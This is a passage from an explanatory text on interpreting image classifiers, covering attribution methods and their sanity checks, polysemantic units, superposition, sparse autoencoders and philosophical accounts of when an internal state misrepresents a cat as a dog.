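Huang and colleagues also measured how much a single axis contributed to the classifier's errors. For each validation image, they found the axis with the strongest evidence against the true class, replaced that evidence with the class's average in the training data, and recomputed the label. Balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, rose from 99.2% to 99.7% for blood cells. For photographs of skin lesions, where there were more errors to correct, it rose from 82.3% to 94.8%. Matching the effect of one corrected axis took 24 corrected features for blood cells and 12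 for skin lesions. These results show that the misleading evidence in an image tends to lie on one axis. The procedure needs the true label, so it can't be used to correct a new diagnosis, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 96 errors it would have reversed.

In a stricter test, they created a known cause of error by drawing a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the skin training set and on 5% of the other lesions. On test images where the dot appeared on the other lesions instead, accuracy fell by 25.1 points. One pole of one axis carried 83% of the evidence that the dot added for melanoma. Removing that axis restored 19.9 points, while removing the best of the other axes lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

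The split is exact because of the classifier's design. To get such a split for an existing network, an engineer would have to replace the head with one of this type, and the explanation would then describe the new classifier. Like the contribution table, the split covers only the last step, from features to scores.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A saliency map can look right even if it has little to do with the network. To test for this, Adebayo and colleagues erased what Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down. At each stage they recomputed the maps for the same photographs, including one of a junco, a small bird. If a map explains the network's decision, it should change beyond recognition as the weights are replaced.

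Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works backward through the network, produced the same picture however much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their output resembled that of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using a neural network. Yet *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that methods that fail this test had done well on other measures of quality.

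The bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers, partly because the formula multiplies by the pixel values, which copies the picture into the map. But the signs of the scores changed. When they ranked the pixels by signed score, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This matters for contrastive questions because the sign separates evidence for "dog" from evidence for "cat". Many published maps show only absolute values, so the fur's −2.60 and the muzzle's +3.45 would both appear bright.

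In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training set but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the shape of the digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the randomisation test depends on the data. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to the object. The paper therefore used images with several objects, and different networks trained to label different objects. On these images, maps from plain gradients and from Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the maps of a random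 network. The paper concludes that the tests give no reason to prefer one of the two methods. This weakens the general case against Guided Backpropagation, but not the finding that its maps of ImageNet photographs were the same for a trained network and a random one.

The test can rule out a method, but passing it doesn't show that a method's maps are accurate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new vision transformer, found that the maps changed greatly, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But a method that computed the right map and then flipped every sign would also pass, since its output would change with the weights just as much.

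### What a positive score does not imply

If Integrated Gradients, applied to the margin, gives the sofa a positive score, it isn't safe to conclude that a more prominent sofa would push the network further towards "dog". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of inference is unsafe for every method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Linearity here means that if the inputs don't interact, each gets the score it would get on its own.

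A network with a single input x is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1.

- In network A, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- In network B, the score climbs from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1.

By completeness, the attribution equals the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, which is 1 for both networks. But a small increase in x raises network A's score and lowers network B's. An attribution of zero can likewise occur where the slope is steep in either direction. The attribution depends on the whole route from the baseline, while the question is about how the network behaves close to the photograph.

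The general result covers any two ways a model might behave near an image. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only the attribution has no guarantee of telling the two behaviors apart better than by guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a clinical-trials study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

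The paper also reports failures on average, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets that included images. These results address the objection that theorems about all possible models reveal little about real ones. Another defense of the methods is that they still compute what their formulas specify. Integrated Gradients, for example, does divide the difference between photograph and baseline among the pixels. The mistake is to treat this division as a forecast of what would happen if the picture changed.

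The theorems don't apply to linear models such as the head, so the contribution table is still valid. Raising the sofa feature by 0.1 raises the margin by 0.07 from any starting point. The theorems do apply to the long computation between pixels and features. Asking why "dog" rather than "cat" doesn't avoid them, because the margin is as complicated a function of the pixels as either logit. Plain gradients give the right answer for very small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network many times. To find out whether the sofa matters, one could replace it with twenty other pieces of furniture and record the margin each time.

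### Where the evidence is and what it is

Even an accurate map shows only where the evidence is. If the map highlights the cat's face, the network may have responded to wrinkles, a shadow, the colour of the nose or the distance between the eyes. Similarly, a person would notice the shape of the spoonbill's neck as the obvious difference from a flamingo, but the map would look the same if the network had used the texture of the feathers there. Huang and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for working with axes instead of maps alone.

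Adding up the evidence in a region can also hide a conflict. Suppose that in the worked example the striped fur and the wrinkled muzzle are both on the cat's face. A perfect map of the margin would give the face −2.60 + 3.45 = +0.85 and the sofa +0.70. The two regions would look almost equally important, and a viewer could not tell that the face contains both the strongest evidence for "dog" and nearly all the evidence for "cat".

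Splitting the margin by feature and drawing a separate map for each would reveal the conflict. Huang and colleagues do this for their axes and also try to say what each axis represents. They use a second AI model, trained on medical images and text, to compare the pictures at the two poles with a list of clinical terms and generate names. On skin lesions, they could check five of the names against structures dermatologists had marked, and four matched. The names can only come from the list, though, and no axis is guaranteed to represent a single clinical property.

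## What a feature inside the network is

In the worked example, the "wrinkled muzzle" feature contributed most to the wrong label. "Wrinkled muzzle" could refer to wrinkles in the photograph, to one unit in the network, or to something an analyst computed from many units. Researchers use the word "feature" for at least five things, and a statement about a feature can be true for one of these meanings but false for another.

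| Meaning | Example | Sign that it is real | Sign that its name is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property of the image | Wrinkles on the animal's muzzle | People can find it in the picture without running the network | The "wrinkles" are a shadow |
| Unit | Unit 1,137 of the last encoder layer | It responds to one kind of input in all its variations, including artificial ones | Another kind of image activates it just as strongly |
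| Direction | One fixed combination of all the units in a layer | Changing one property of the picture moves the activations along it | Changing a different property does so too |
| Dictionary entry | Entry 412 of a sparse autoencoder | It appears again when someone retrains the autoencoder from other random weights | The name doesn't predict which new images activate it |
| Human concept | What people mean by "wrinkled muzzle" | People agree on which pictures show it | They use the word for different things, as with "tiger cat" |

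People who ask whether a feature is real usually want to know whether it tracks one property of the image or a mixture of several. Units, directions and dictionary entries all exist in a trivial sense, because a unit is a number the network computes, any list of weights defines a direction, and a dictionary contains whatever its training produced.

A feature's name is a separate claim from the claim that the feature exists, and a real feature may not have a good name. *Zoom In* describes units that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other. They seem to help find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. Nobody had a word for this property before, and the units confused the researchers at first.

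### Units that respond to unrelated things

*Zoom In* makes a careful case that some units of InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet), including a family that responds to curves, each stand for one concept. When a program adjusts an image to activate one of these curve units as strongly as possible, curves appear in the image. The photographs that activate the unit most show curves at a certain angle, and drawings of curves also activate it. As the picture is rotated, the unit gradually stops responding and the unit for the next angle starts.

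The connections are also consistent with the unit detecting curves. The weights that feed a curve unit form the shape of a curve, and the later units that receive its output respond to things like circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They concede that these tests could miss a rare second kind of image that activates the unit.

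The same network contains a unit, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to activate the unit show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a property they share, such as two round shapes that could be eyes or headlights. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

Suppose unit 4e:55 contributes most to the margin when a network labels a cat "sports car". The unit's activation is the same whether we call it a cat-face unit, which suggests that the network tied cat faces to the wrong class, or a car-front unit, which suggests that it responded to a car in the background. *Zoom In* adds that a connection between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations, so tracing the error back through the layers gets harder with every step.

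Single units can still be useful. *Zoom In* argued that most were understandable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that certain units in language models are as sparse a basis as the features that sparse autoencoders find. That result doesn't cover vision models, and a description that needs few units can still include units that nobody can name.

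### More features than dimensions

To read a direction, a program multiplies each unit's activation by the direction's weight for that unit and adds up the products, just as the head does for a class. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as such directions. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of the hypothesis in which the network also has many more of these directions than units, any two of them are nearly perpendicular, and only a few are active at a time.

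A layer with 768 units can have at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions. If a network encodes more features than that in the layer, some of their directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. A toy layer with two units and invented weights shows the drawback of this overlap.

| Feature | Weight of unit 1 | Weight of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 0 |
| Dog face | 0.5 | 0.87 |
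| Car front | −0.5 | 0.87 |

The cat-face and dog-face directions are 60 degrees apart, as are the dog-face and car-front directions. A cat face of strength 1 produces the activations (1, 0). The dog-face reading is then 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees, even though the picture contains no dog. If the head gave this reading a weight of 1.8 for "dog", the cat's face would add 0.90 to the "dog" score.

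A later layer can filter out some of this interference. If it subtracts 0.5 from the dog-face reading and sets negative results to zero, the false reading disappears. But the reading for a real dog face of strength 1 also drops to 0.5, and a cat face of strength 1.4 still produces a dog-face reading of 0.2.

No filter helps when two features occur together and their activations add up to those of a third. A cat face and a car front, both of strength 1, together give the activations (0.5, 0.87), the same as a dog face. From this layer on, the network can't distinguish a cat in front of a car from a dog. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

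Overlaps are much smaller in a realistic layer. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, so one cat face would barely change the value along the dog-face direction. But these overlaps can add up, and with 100 other features of strength 1 active at once, the typical interference is about 0.36.

A layer can have polysemantic units without using superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, lists three other ways such units can arise. In the simplest, the features' directions are perpendicular but don't line up with the units. If the weights for "cat face" are (0.71, 0.71) and those for "car front" are (0.71, −0.71), the first unit responds to both. The two directions still don't interfere, so reading them instead of the units separates the cat from the car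 perfectly.

The hypothesis may be only partly true. Chiaburu and colleagues cite work on concepts that no single direction captures, because they span several dimensions or interact with each other. An animal's pose, for example, might need a curved surface in activation space instead of a line. They also note that a set of directions can satisfy all three further claims without matching any human concept.

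### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

If the features are directions that overlap, somebody has to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the usual form:

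z = σ(W_enc · (h − b))

ĥ = W_dec · z + b

Here h is the list of activations that the classifier computes for an image or a patch, and b is a learned constant. W_enc turns h into one number per dictionary entry, and σ sets most of these numbers to zero, for example by replacing all negative numbers with zero. The result, z, is the list of the entries' activations. W_dec stores a direction for each entry, and ĥ is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its entry's activation.

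Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first part measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activations. The second part adds up the activations of all entries, and the constant λ sets its weight. Some newer designs drop the second part and keep only the K largest activations.

In the toy layer, a dictionary that contains all three directions can reconstruct the activations (0.5, 0.87) perfectly as either one dog face or a cat face plus a car front, so only the penalty distinguishes the two. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the dog face and 0.2 for the pair, so training favours "dog face". This is usually the better guess, since most pictures show one thing at a time, but it is wrong for a cat in front of a car.

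Nothing in the loss refers to cats, dogs or any other concept. The autoencoder learns from activations alone, often from a huge number of them. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) used 500 million image patches for each layer of a CLIP vision transformer. Researchers have to check afterwards whether the entries match concepts.

### How an entry gets its name

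Usually someone looks at the images or patches that activate an entry most strongly and writes down what they have in common. Chiaburu and colleagues automated this by dividing each image into a 4-by-4 grid and having an AI model describe each square. They then gave a language model the descriptions and activations for five images that strongly activated the entry, and it proposed a name.

The researchers tested the name by having a language model use it to predict the activation in each square of ten other images, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. When they shuffled the descriptions at random, the average score for one autoencoder fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the method depends on what the pictures show.

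They also gave the task to 16 people. For 14 images, the people's scores and the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. The survey covered only two entries, "branches" and "water", which are easier to describe than, for example, a texture of fur.

Naming an entry after the images that activate it most can go wrong when several properties occur together. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of entries that are active in nearly the same places but encode different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. To separate them, the researchers raise or lower one entry's activation and use a decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. The photographs that most activated one entry showed pale tail feathers, but they could also have suggested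 the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Raising the entry's activation turned the tail white.

Gu and colleagues then measured how well different kinds of evidence explain an entry. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra received one kind of evidence and two new photographs, and had to say which of the two activated the entry more. The photographs in each pair were similar overall, so the task was difficult, and guessing gives 50%. These are the percentages of correct answers for two vision encoders:

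| Evidence | Bird photographs (NABirds), DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Most active images | 66.3 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Most and least active images | 73.0 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| The same plus altered pictures | 74.8 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

In every setting, a description in words was less useful than the images that activated the feature most, although the same model had written the description after seeing such images. Adding the images with the lowest activation helped more than adding the altered pictures, which improved the result in seven of eight settings, but by less than two percentage points. For an analyst studying what the "wrinkled muzzle" feature responds to, this suggests looking at similar animals that do not activate it as well as those that do.

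A visible change in an altered picture may come partly from the decoder or from entries other than the one being adjusted. When Gu and colleagues raised or lowered a single patch-level entry, its measured response went in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The figure was 87.0% for whole-image entries, which they steered through many patch-level entries at once.

### Where a feature is active and what activates it

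An analyst can't tell from an entry's name, even a correct one, which part of the photograph activated it. In a vision transformer, self-attention mixes information from all patches, so an entry can be active at one patch because of something in another. Han and colleagues describe an entry they call "Despair". In one picture it was most active at a patch of background floor, but its activation came from spilled pills elsewhere. The entry responded only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

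To find what activated the entry, the researchers applied attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, to its activation instead of to a class score. They then tested the resulting ranking of image patches by adding patches of the original to a blank image, most important first. If the ranking is right, the entry's activation should recover after only a few patches.

In all reported layers, ranking the patches by attribution restored the activation much faster than ranking them by how active the entry was in each patch. AttnLRP, an attribution method designed for transformers, worked best, and gave a modest improvement even for entries whose most active patches did show what the entry seemed to mean. The test checks the attributions by running the network on the inserted patches. But a mostly blank image is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the entry may behave differently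 on it.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 entries of each layer by eye, though they admit that their judgements are subjective. Before layer 9, they found few entries whose most active patches were in the wrong place, and all of these were active only at the class token. The share rose to about 14% at layer 22, and late layers are where one would look for features such as "dog face". If a "wrinkled muzzle" entry is active at a patch of sofa, the cause may still be the cat elsewhere in the image.

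### How well the dictionaries hold up

Klotz and colleagues describe three ways in which a dictionary can divide things up differently from people. The examples here are invented.

- In feature splitting, several entries share one concept. Instead of "cat face", the dictionary has separate entries for tabby faces and Siamese faces.
- In feature absorption, a general entry goes silent where a more specific one takes over. A "cat" entry responds to most cats but not to Persians, because "Persian cat" already covers them. One active entry costs less than two, so the sparsity penalty encourages this.
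- In feature composition, things that often occur together share an entry, such as "cat on a sofa".

To measure such problems, the researchers first matched dictionary entries to properties that people had marked in photographs. They allowed several entries to represent one property, because "striped belly" might be split into one entry for stripes and another for bellies. A match shows only that the entries and the property tend to occur together, so the researchers also generated pairs of images that differ in a single property, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. The matched entries should switch on when the property appears and off when it disappears.

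Across autoencoders trained on CLIP and on another vision model, DINOv2, entries in larger dictionaries matched the marked properties better but tended to respond less reliably when the property changed. Medium-sized dictionaries balanced the two best. A bigger dictionary contains more entries that fit a property by chance, so a good match on existing photographs is weak evidence that an entry encodes the property.

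Other common measures are hard to interpret because they disagree. Chiaburu and colleagues compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. The reconstructions captured 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, but the naming scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. A second measure, of how closely the images that activate an entry resemble each other, never exceeded 0.11. The two measures did not correlate strongly with each other or with how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations.

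The linear representation hypothesis could still be true despite these low scores. The network may encode concepts as directions that the autoencoders failed to find, and the verbal descriptions lose visual detail, which lowers the naming score even for a clean entry. Many of the autoencoders were also hardly sparse. In nine of the 27 combinations, about half of all entries were active at once, and in another nine, about a fifth were. The remaining nine activated under 1% of their entries and had naming scores between 0.28 and 0.43.

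A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the directions that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with some directions active far more often than others. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequently active, and the best recovered 43%. If the same holds for image classifiers, autoencoders are most likely to miss features that are rare in the training data, and those features may matter most for an unusual cat.

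They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These baselines scored 0.87 on a test of whether descriptions predict an entry's activation, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of whether changing entries edits the model's answers cleanly, the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoders 0.72.

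The baselines that came closest could still learn somewhat, because their directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. When the directions were fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. For vision, Korznikov and colleagues compared only example features from CLIP and gave no scores. They present their results as a criticism of the tests and don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless.

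Klotz and colleagues offer a partial answer for vision. Of the measures they tried, only their matching score and their paired-image test reliably separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. But their untrained autoencoders had random weights throughout, which makes them easier to beat than baselines that have learned everything except their directions. Running the paired-image test on those stronger baselines would be useful.

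Another check is to retrain the autoencoder on the same activations, changing only its random starting weights. If the two versions divide the activations differently, at least one of them doesn't give the network's own division. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) makes this comparison, and Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found autoencoder features unstable.

### A "cat" feature that responds to a raccoon

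An analyst might find an entry that responds to photographs of cats, name it "cat", and then see it respond to a raccoon. The network may encode raccoons partly as cats, or the autoencoder may have merged two things that the network represents separately.

A raccoon's reading on the autoencoder's "cat" entry doesn't by itself show whether the overlap between cat and raccoon is in the network or was introduced by the autoencoder. If the network's own cat and raccoon directions are 60 degrees apart, a raccoon of strength 1 reads as 0.5 on the network's cat direction. If the two directions are perpendicular but the autoencoder's "cat" entry is tilted 30 degrees towards the raccoon direction, a cat of strength 1 reads as 0.87 on the entry and the raccoon again reads as 0.5, although the raccoon reads as zero on the network's cat direction.

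Training several autoencoders of different sizes gives some evidence about whether a cat feature's response to raccoons comes from the network or from the autoencoder. If the response disappears in most of them, it probably came from the first autoencoder. If it persists, the network is a likelier cause, but autoencoders trained with the same loss can share a bias. Comparing the activations for labelled cats and raccoons directly doesn't rely on an autoencoder, though it doesn't settle what makes a direction represent cats. Even if the overlap comes from the network, a later layer may correct it, so an imperfect cat feature in one layer doesn't have to produce a wrong label.

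The same uncertainty applies when the network labels a cat "dog". If a "dog face" entry is active, the encoder may have responded to the cat as it does to dogs, or the entry may partly represent cats. If the "cat" entry is inactive, the network may still have detected the cat, because a "tabby" entry may have absorbed that part of the concept.

The cause may also be missing from the dictionary. The head receives the original activations, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. An analyst can check for a missing cause by passing the reconstruction to the head instead. If the label changes from "dog" to "cat", the reconstruction has lost or distorted something the error depended on, so the list of active entries can't fully explain the error.

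## Representing a cat as a dog

When a photograph of a cat activates a network's "dog face" feature, the network represents the cat as a dog only if the feature still means "dog" in that case. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the vehicle of a representation, which is the unit, direction or pattern of activity, and its content, which is what it stands for. An engineer can print out the vehicle as a list of numbers. The content is harder to establish, because the numbers don't show why the vehicle should stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

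Machine learning researchers often call any activation inside a network a representation. In this sense, a representation cannot be wrong, because it is whatever the network computed. To say that a network represented a cat as a dog, we need a stricter sense, one with a standard that the activation can fail to meet.

### The disjunction problem

Fodor's puzzle about the dog and the badly lit horse is an objection to a simple theory of content, which is step 1 below. Applied to a state D inside an image classifier, it goes like this:

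1. A state means whatever reliably causes it.
2. Dogs reliably cause D.
3. Some cats, say those with wrinkled muzzles, also reliably cause D.
4. So D means "dog or wrinkle-muzzled cat".
5. A wrinkle-muzzled cat is a dog or a wrinkle-muzzled cat, so D is correct when such a cat causes it.
6. The same goes for anything else that reliably causes D, so D is never wrong.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in step 4. If the argument is sound, the label "dog" can still be wrong, but nothing inside the network represents a cat as a dog.

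The word "reliably" doesn't help much, because a trained classifier normally computes the same activations every time it receives the same picture, so it repeats its wrong labels as consistently as its correct ones. A person, by contrast, might mistake a cat for a dog only once, in bad light.

Replacing causes with statistics doesn't help either. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose D is active for all of 1,000 dogs and for 50 of 1,000 cats. D's activity then provides about 0.86 bits of information about whether the animal is a dog, and about 1.00 bits about whether it is "a dog or one of those 50 cats". If D represented whatever it shared the most mutual information with, it would represent the disjunction.

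Dretske, one of the philosophers who based content on information, used a stricter notion of information. In his sense, a state carries the information that a dog is present only if a dog is present (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024). A state whose content was just the information it carried could therefore never misrepresent anything.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person with normal sight to one wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The person wearing the glasses reaches left for an object on the right, and we would like to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But their internal states carry as much information about the scene as those of the person with normal sight, so information alone gives no reason to call either of them wrong.

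Information also doesn't determine a single content. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one, and Baker and colleagues point out that such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. Similarly, D could mean "dog", "wrinkled muzzle" or "this arrangement of dark pixels". What D means affects where the error is. D is inaccurate if it means "dog", but if it means "wrinkled muzzle" and the cat has one, D is accurate and the error is in how the network uses it.

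### Content fixed by history

The first premise is false according to teleosemantics, a family of theories that Landau and Keren trace to the philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan and to Dretske's later work. In these theories, the content of a state depends on its function, in the sense of its purpose, just as the function of the heart is to pump blood.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a 2025 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, applies this to neural networks. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived and reproduced. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops is malfunctioning. If D has the function of responding to dogs, it malfunctions when it responds to a cat. In a network, training takes the place of natural selection, so to find out what D means, researchers must study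 what training optimised it to do as well as what activates it now.

This suits image classifiers fairly well, because their training uses stored labels as an explicit standard. But the labels often don't settle what a state represents. If no cat in the training set had a wrinkled muzzle, a state that responded to wrinkled muzzles might have reduced the loss just as much as one that responded to dogs, so the training history doesn't determine which of the two the state represents. And if the training set labelled some cats "dog", training also rewarded responding to those cats.

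A network may also be trained in more than one stage. An encoder might first learn ImageNet's narrow classes and later receive a new head for "cat" and "dog". It is unclear which stage should determine the functions of the encoder's states.

The best-known objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. The copy behaves like an ordinary person, but it has no evolutionary history, so on the classical theory its states have no content.

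Suppose, similarly, that a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained classifier. The two networks give every picture the same label, but according to the theory only the trained one can represent a cat as a dog. An engineer trying to fix a wrong label would find no difference between them.

Landau and Keren describe the philosopher Nicholas Shea's reply. He accepts that a brand-new Swampman has no settled content, but its states can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. On this view, functions can come from learning or design as well as from evolution, so the account covers trained networks, which the purely evolutionary version excludes. A trained network still differs from its accidental twin, but the difference is temporary if the twin goes on to learn from feedback.

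*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) also appeals to history. It argues that some language models, particularly those trained further on human feedback, have the right causal and historical relations to the world for their internal states to have intrinsic meaning. Such meaning doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. In their view, training on images as well as text is not enough by itself, so we can't assume that a "dog" direction in CLIP has intrinsic meaning just because CLIP was trained on photographs of dogs.

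*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that teleosemantics is also limited to explaining the content of states in a system that already uses them as representations. It was never meant to explain how such a system arises. This limit matters less for a trained classifier than for a network at the start of training, when its weights are still random.

### Content judged by predictions, or by our labels

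One commenter on the LessWrong dialogue rejects the appeal to function and proposes looking at the predictions a state leads to. Suppose a cow at night activates an observer's "horse" neuron. If the observer confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, the activation was a mistake. If the observer expects brown fur or black-and-white spots with equal probability, the neuron may simply mean "horse or cow at night".

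The commenter also wants a theory in which perceptions of stars and comets can be right or wrong, even if telling them apart never helped anyone's ancestors survive. The proposal allows this. It also treats Swampman like everyone else, since he makes the same predictions they do.

An image classifier is a difficult case because it predicts only the probabilities of its labels. A network that removes noise from pictures might turn the dim cow into a clear horse, which would be good evidence of a mistake. But suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.82 for a certain kind of picture, and 82% of such pictures show dogs. Its predictions are accurate overall, so the proposal gives no clear reason to say that it misrepresents the other 18%, even though it labels all of them "dog".

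The remaining option is to accept that internal states are wrong only relative to our labels. Steve, one of the dialogue's two participants, leans towards this view for simple classifiers. If a network labels a raccoon as a cat, we can call this misrepresentation because our standard is that the network should pick out real cats. He compares it to a false statement on Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only through its readers. But he doesn't think this solves the philosophers' problem, since they wanted to explain how a physical system could be wrong by its own standard, without an interpreter.

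Relying on our standard is less of a problem when explaining a wrong label, because a label is wrong only relative to a standard. But the labels people give photographs don't specify what feature 1,137 is supposed to track. Anyone who claims that the feature misrepresents a cat first has to say which property it should encode, and then show that the network uses it that way.

### Three criteria and their tests

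*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns these ideas into tests. The paper is about language models, but its definitions apply to any network that researchers can divide into an upstream part, which computes some activations, and a downstream part, which uses them. Harding stipulates the network's task and asks what the activations represent relative to it, which avoids the dispute over intrinsic meaning. She argues that explanations would need such a definition even if networks had no meaning independent of us.

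Her criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property are as follows:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property for some input.

The tests rely on probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations and predict the property. Here is how they would work for the property "has a dog's muzzle":

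| Criterion | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe on some photographs and test it on others | The probe predicts well on the new photographs |
| Use | For dogs that the network labels correctly, change the activations so that probes become less certain about the muzzle | The network becomes worse at telling these dogs from cats |
| Misrepresentation | For a cat labelled "dog", change the activations so that probes move towards the true answer, "not a dog's muzzle" | The label moves towards "cat" |

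In the second and third tests, probes for other properties, such as fur or furniture, must give about the same answers as before. Otherwise the change might have affected the label through one of those properties. Harding also requires the output to change in an expected way. If making the probes less certain about the muzzle changed the label from "dog" to "teapot", the intervention would probably have damaged something else.

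In the worked example, lowering the muzzle activation from 1.5 to 0.5 changes the label to "cat". If probes classify 1.5 as a dog's muzzle and 0.5 as a cat's, the encoder misrepresented the muzzle by Harding's test. Setting the feature to zero would also change the label, but that removes the feature's contribution instead of correcting it, so it is better evidence that the network uses the feature than that the encoder misrepresented the muzzle.

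Failing to represent a property is different from misrepresenting it. If a network's activations carry no information about muzzles, the network can't misrepresent them. It misrepresents the cat's muzzle only if its activations track muzzles in general but represent this one incorrectly.

Experiments can only approximate these tests, so the evidence they give comes in degrees. A single probe may use the activations differently from the rest of the network, so the interventions have to work for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the network. Nobody can train all of these probes or check every other property. Harding suggests training several probes, controlling for a limited list of properties, and comparing the results with the effects of random changes of the same size.

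*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses the same kind of criterion but identifies a state's content through its role in an algorithm. It describes a hypothetical network that almost implements a small circuit for comparing shapes. For some inputs, the relevant part of the network misrepresents two things as the same, which the paper suggests may help to explain the wrong label. This approach gives "misrepresents" a precise meaning if somebody already knows which algorithm the network nearly implements, but nobody has a complete algorithm for telling cats from dogs.

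### An objection to the third criterion

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts Harding's information criterion and largely accepts her use criterion, but argues that misrepresentation needn't be a criterion for representation. Harding includes it because she wants misrepresentation to explain a network's failures, just as information and use explain its successes. Yetman replies that explaining either requires knowing how the system uses the representation.

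His example is a map of Toronto. A driver who lines up an accurate map with a compass and follows it will keep arriving at the right place, but one who holds the same map the wrong way round will keep getting lost. If a map shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, someone who drives only on highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map.

Yetman sets four conditions of his own for a state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, the system must be able to exploit this information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. Robust behaviour survives small changes in the circumstances, but it doesn't have to be successful. Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task, because a map of Toronto should help to explain trips between any two points in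 the city.

Other authors also treat the third criterion as different from the first two. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the possibility of misrepresentation more as a condition that a good theory of content must meet than as something that determines content. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out requirements for belief-like states in language models, calls the criterion redundant for its purposes.

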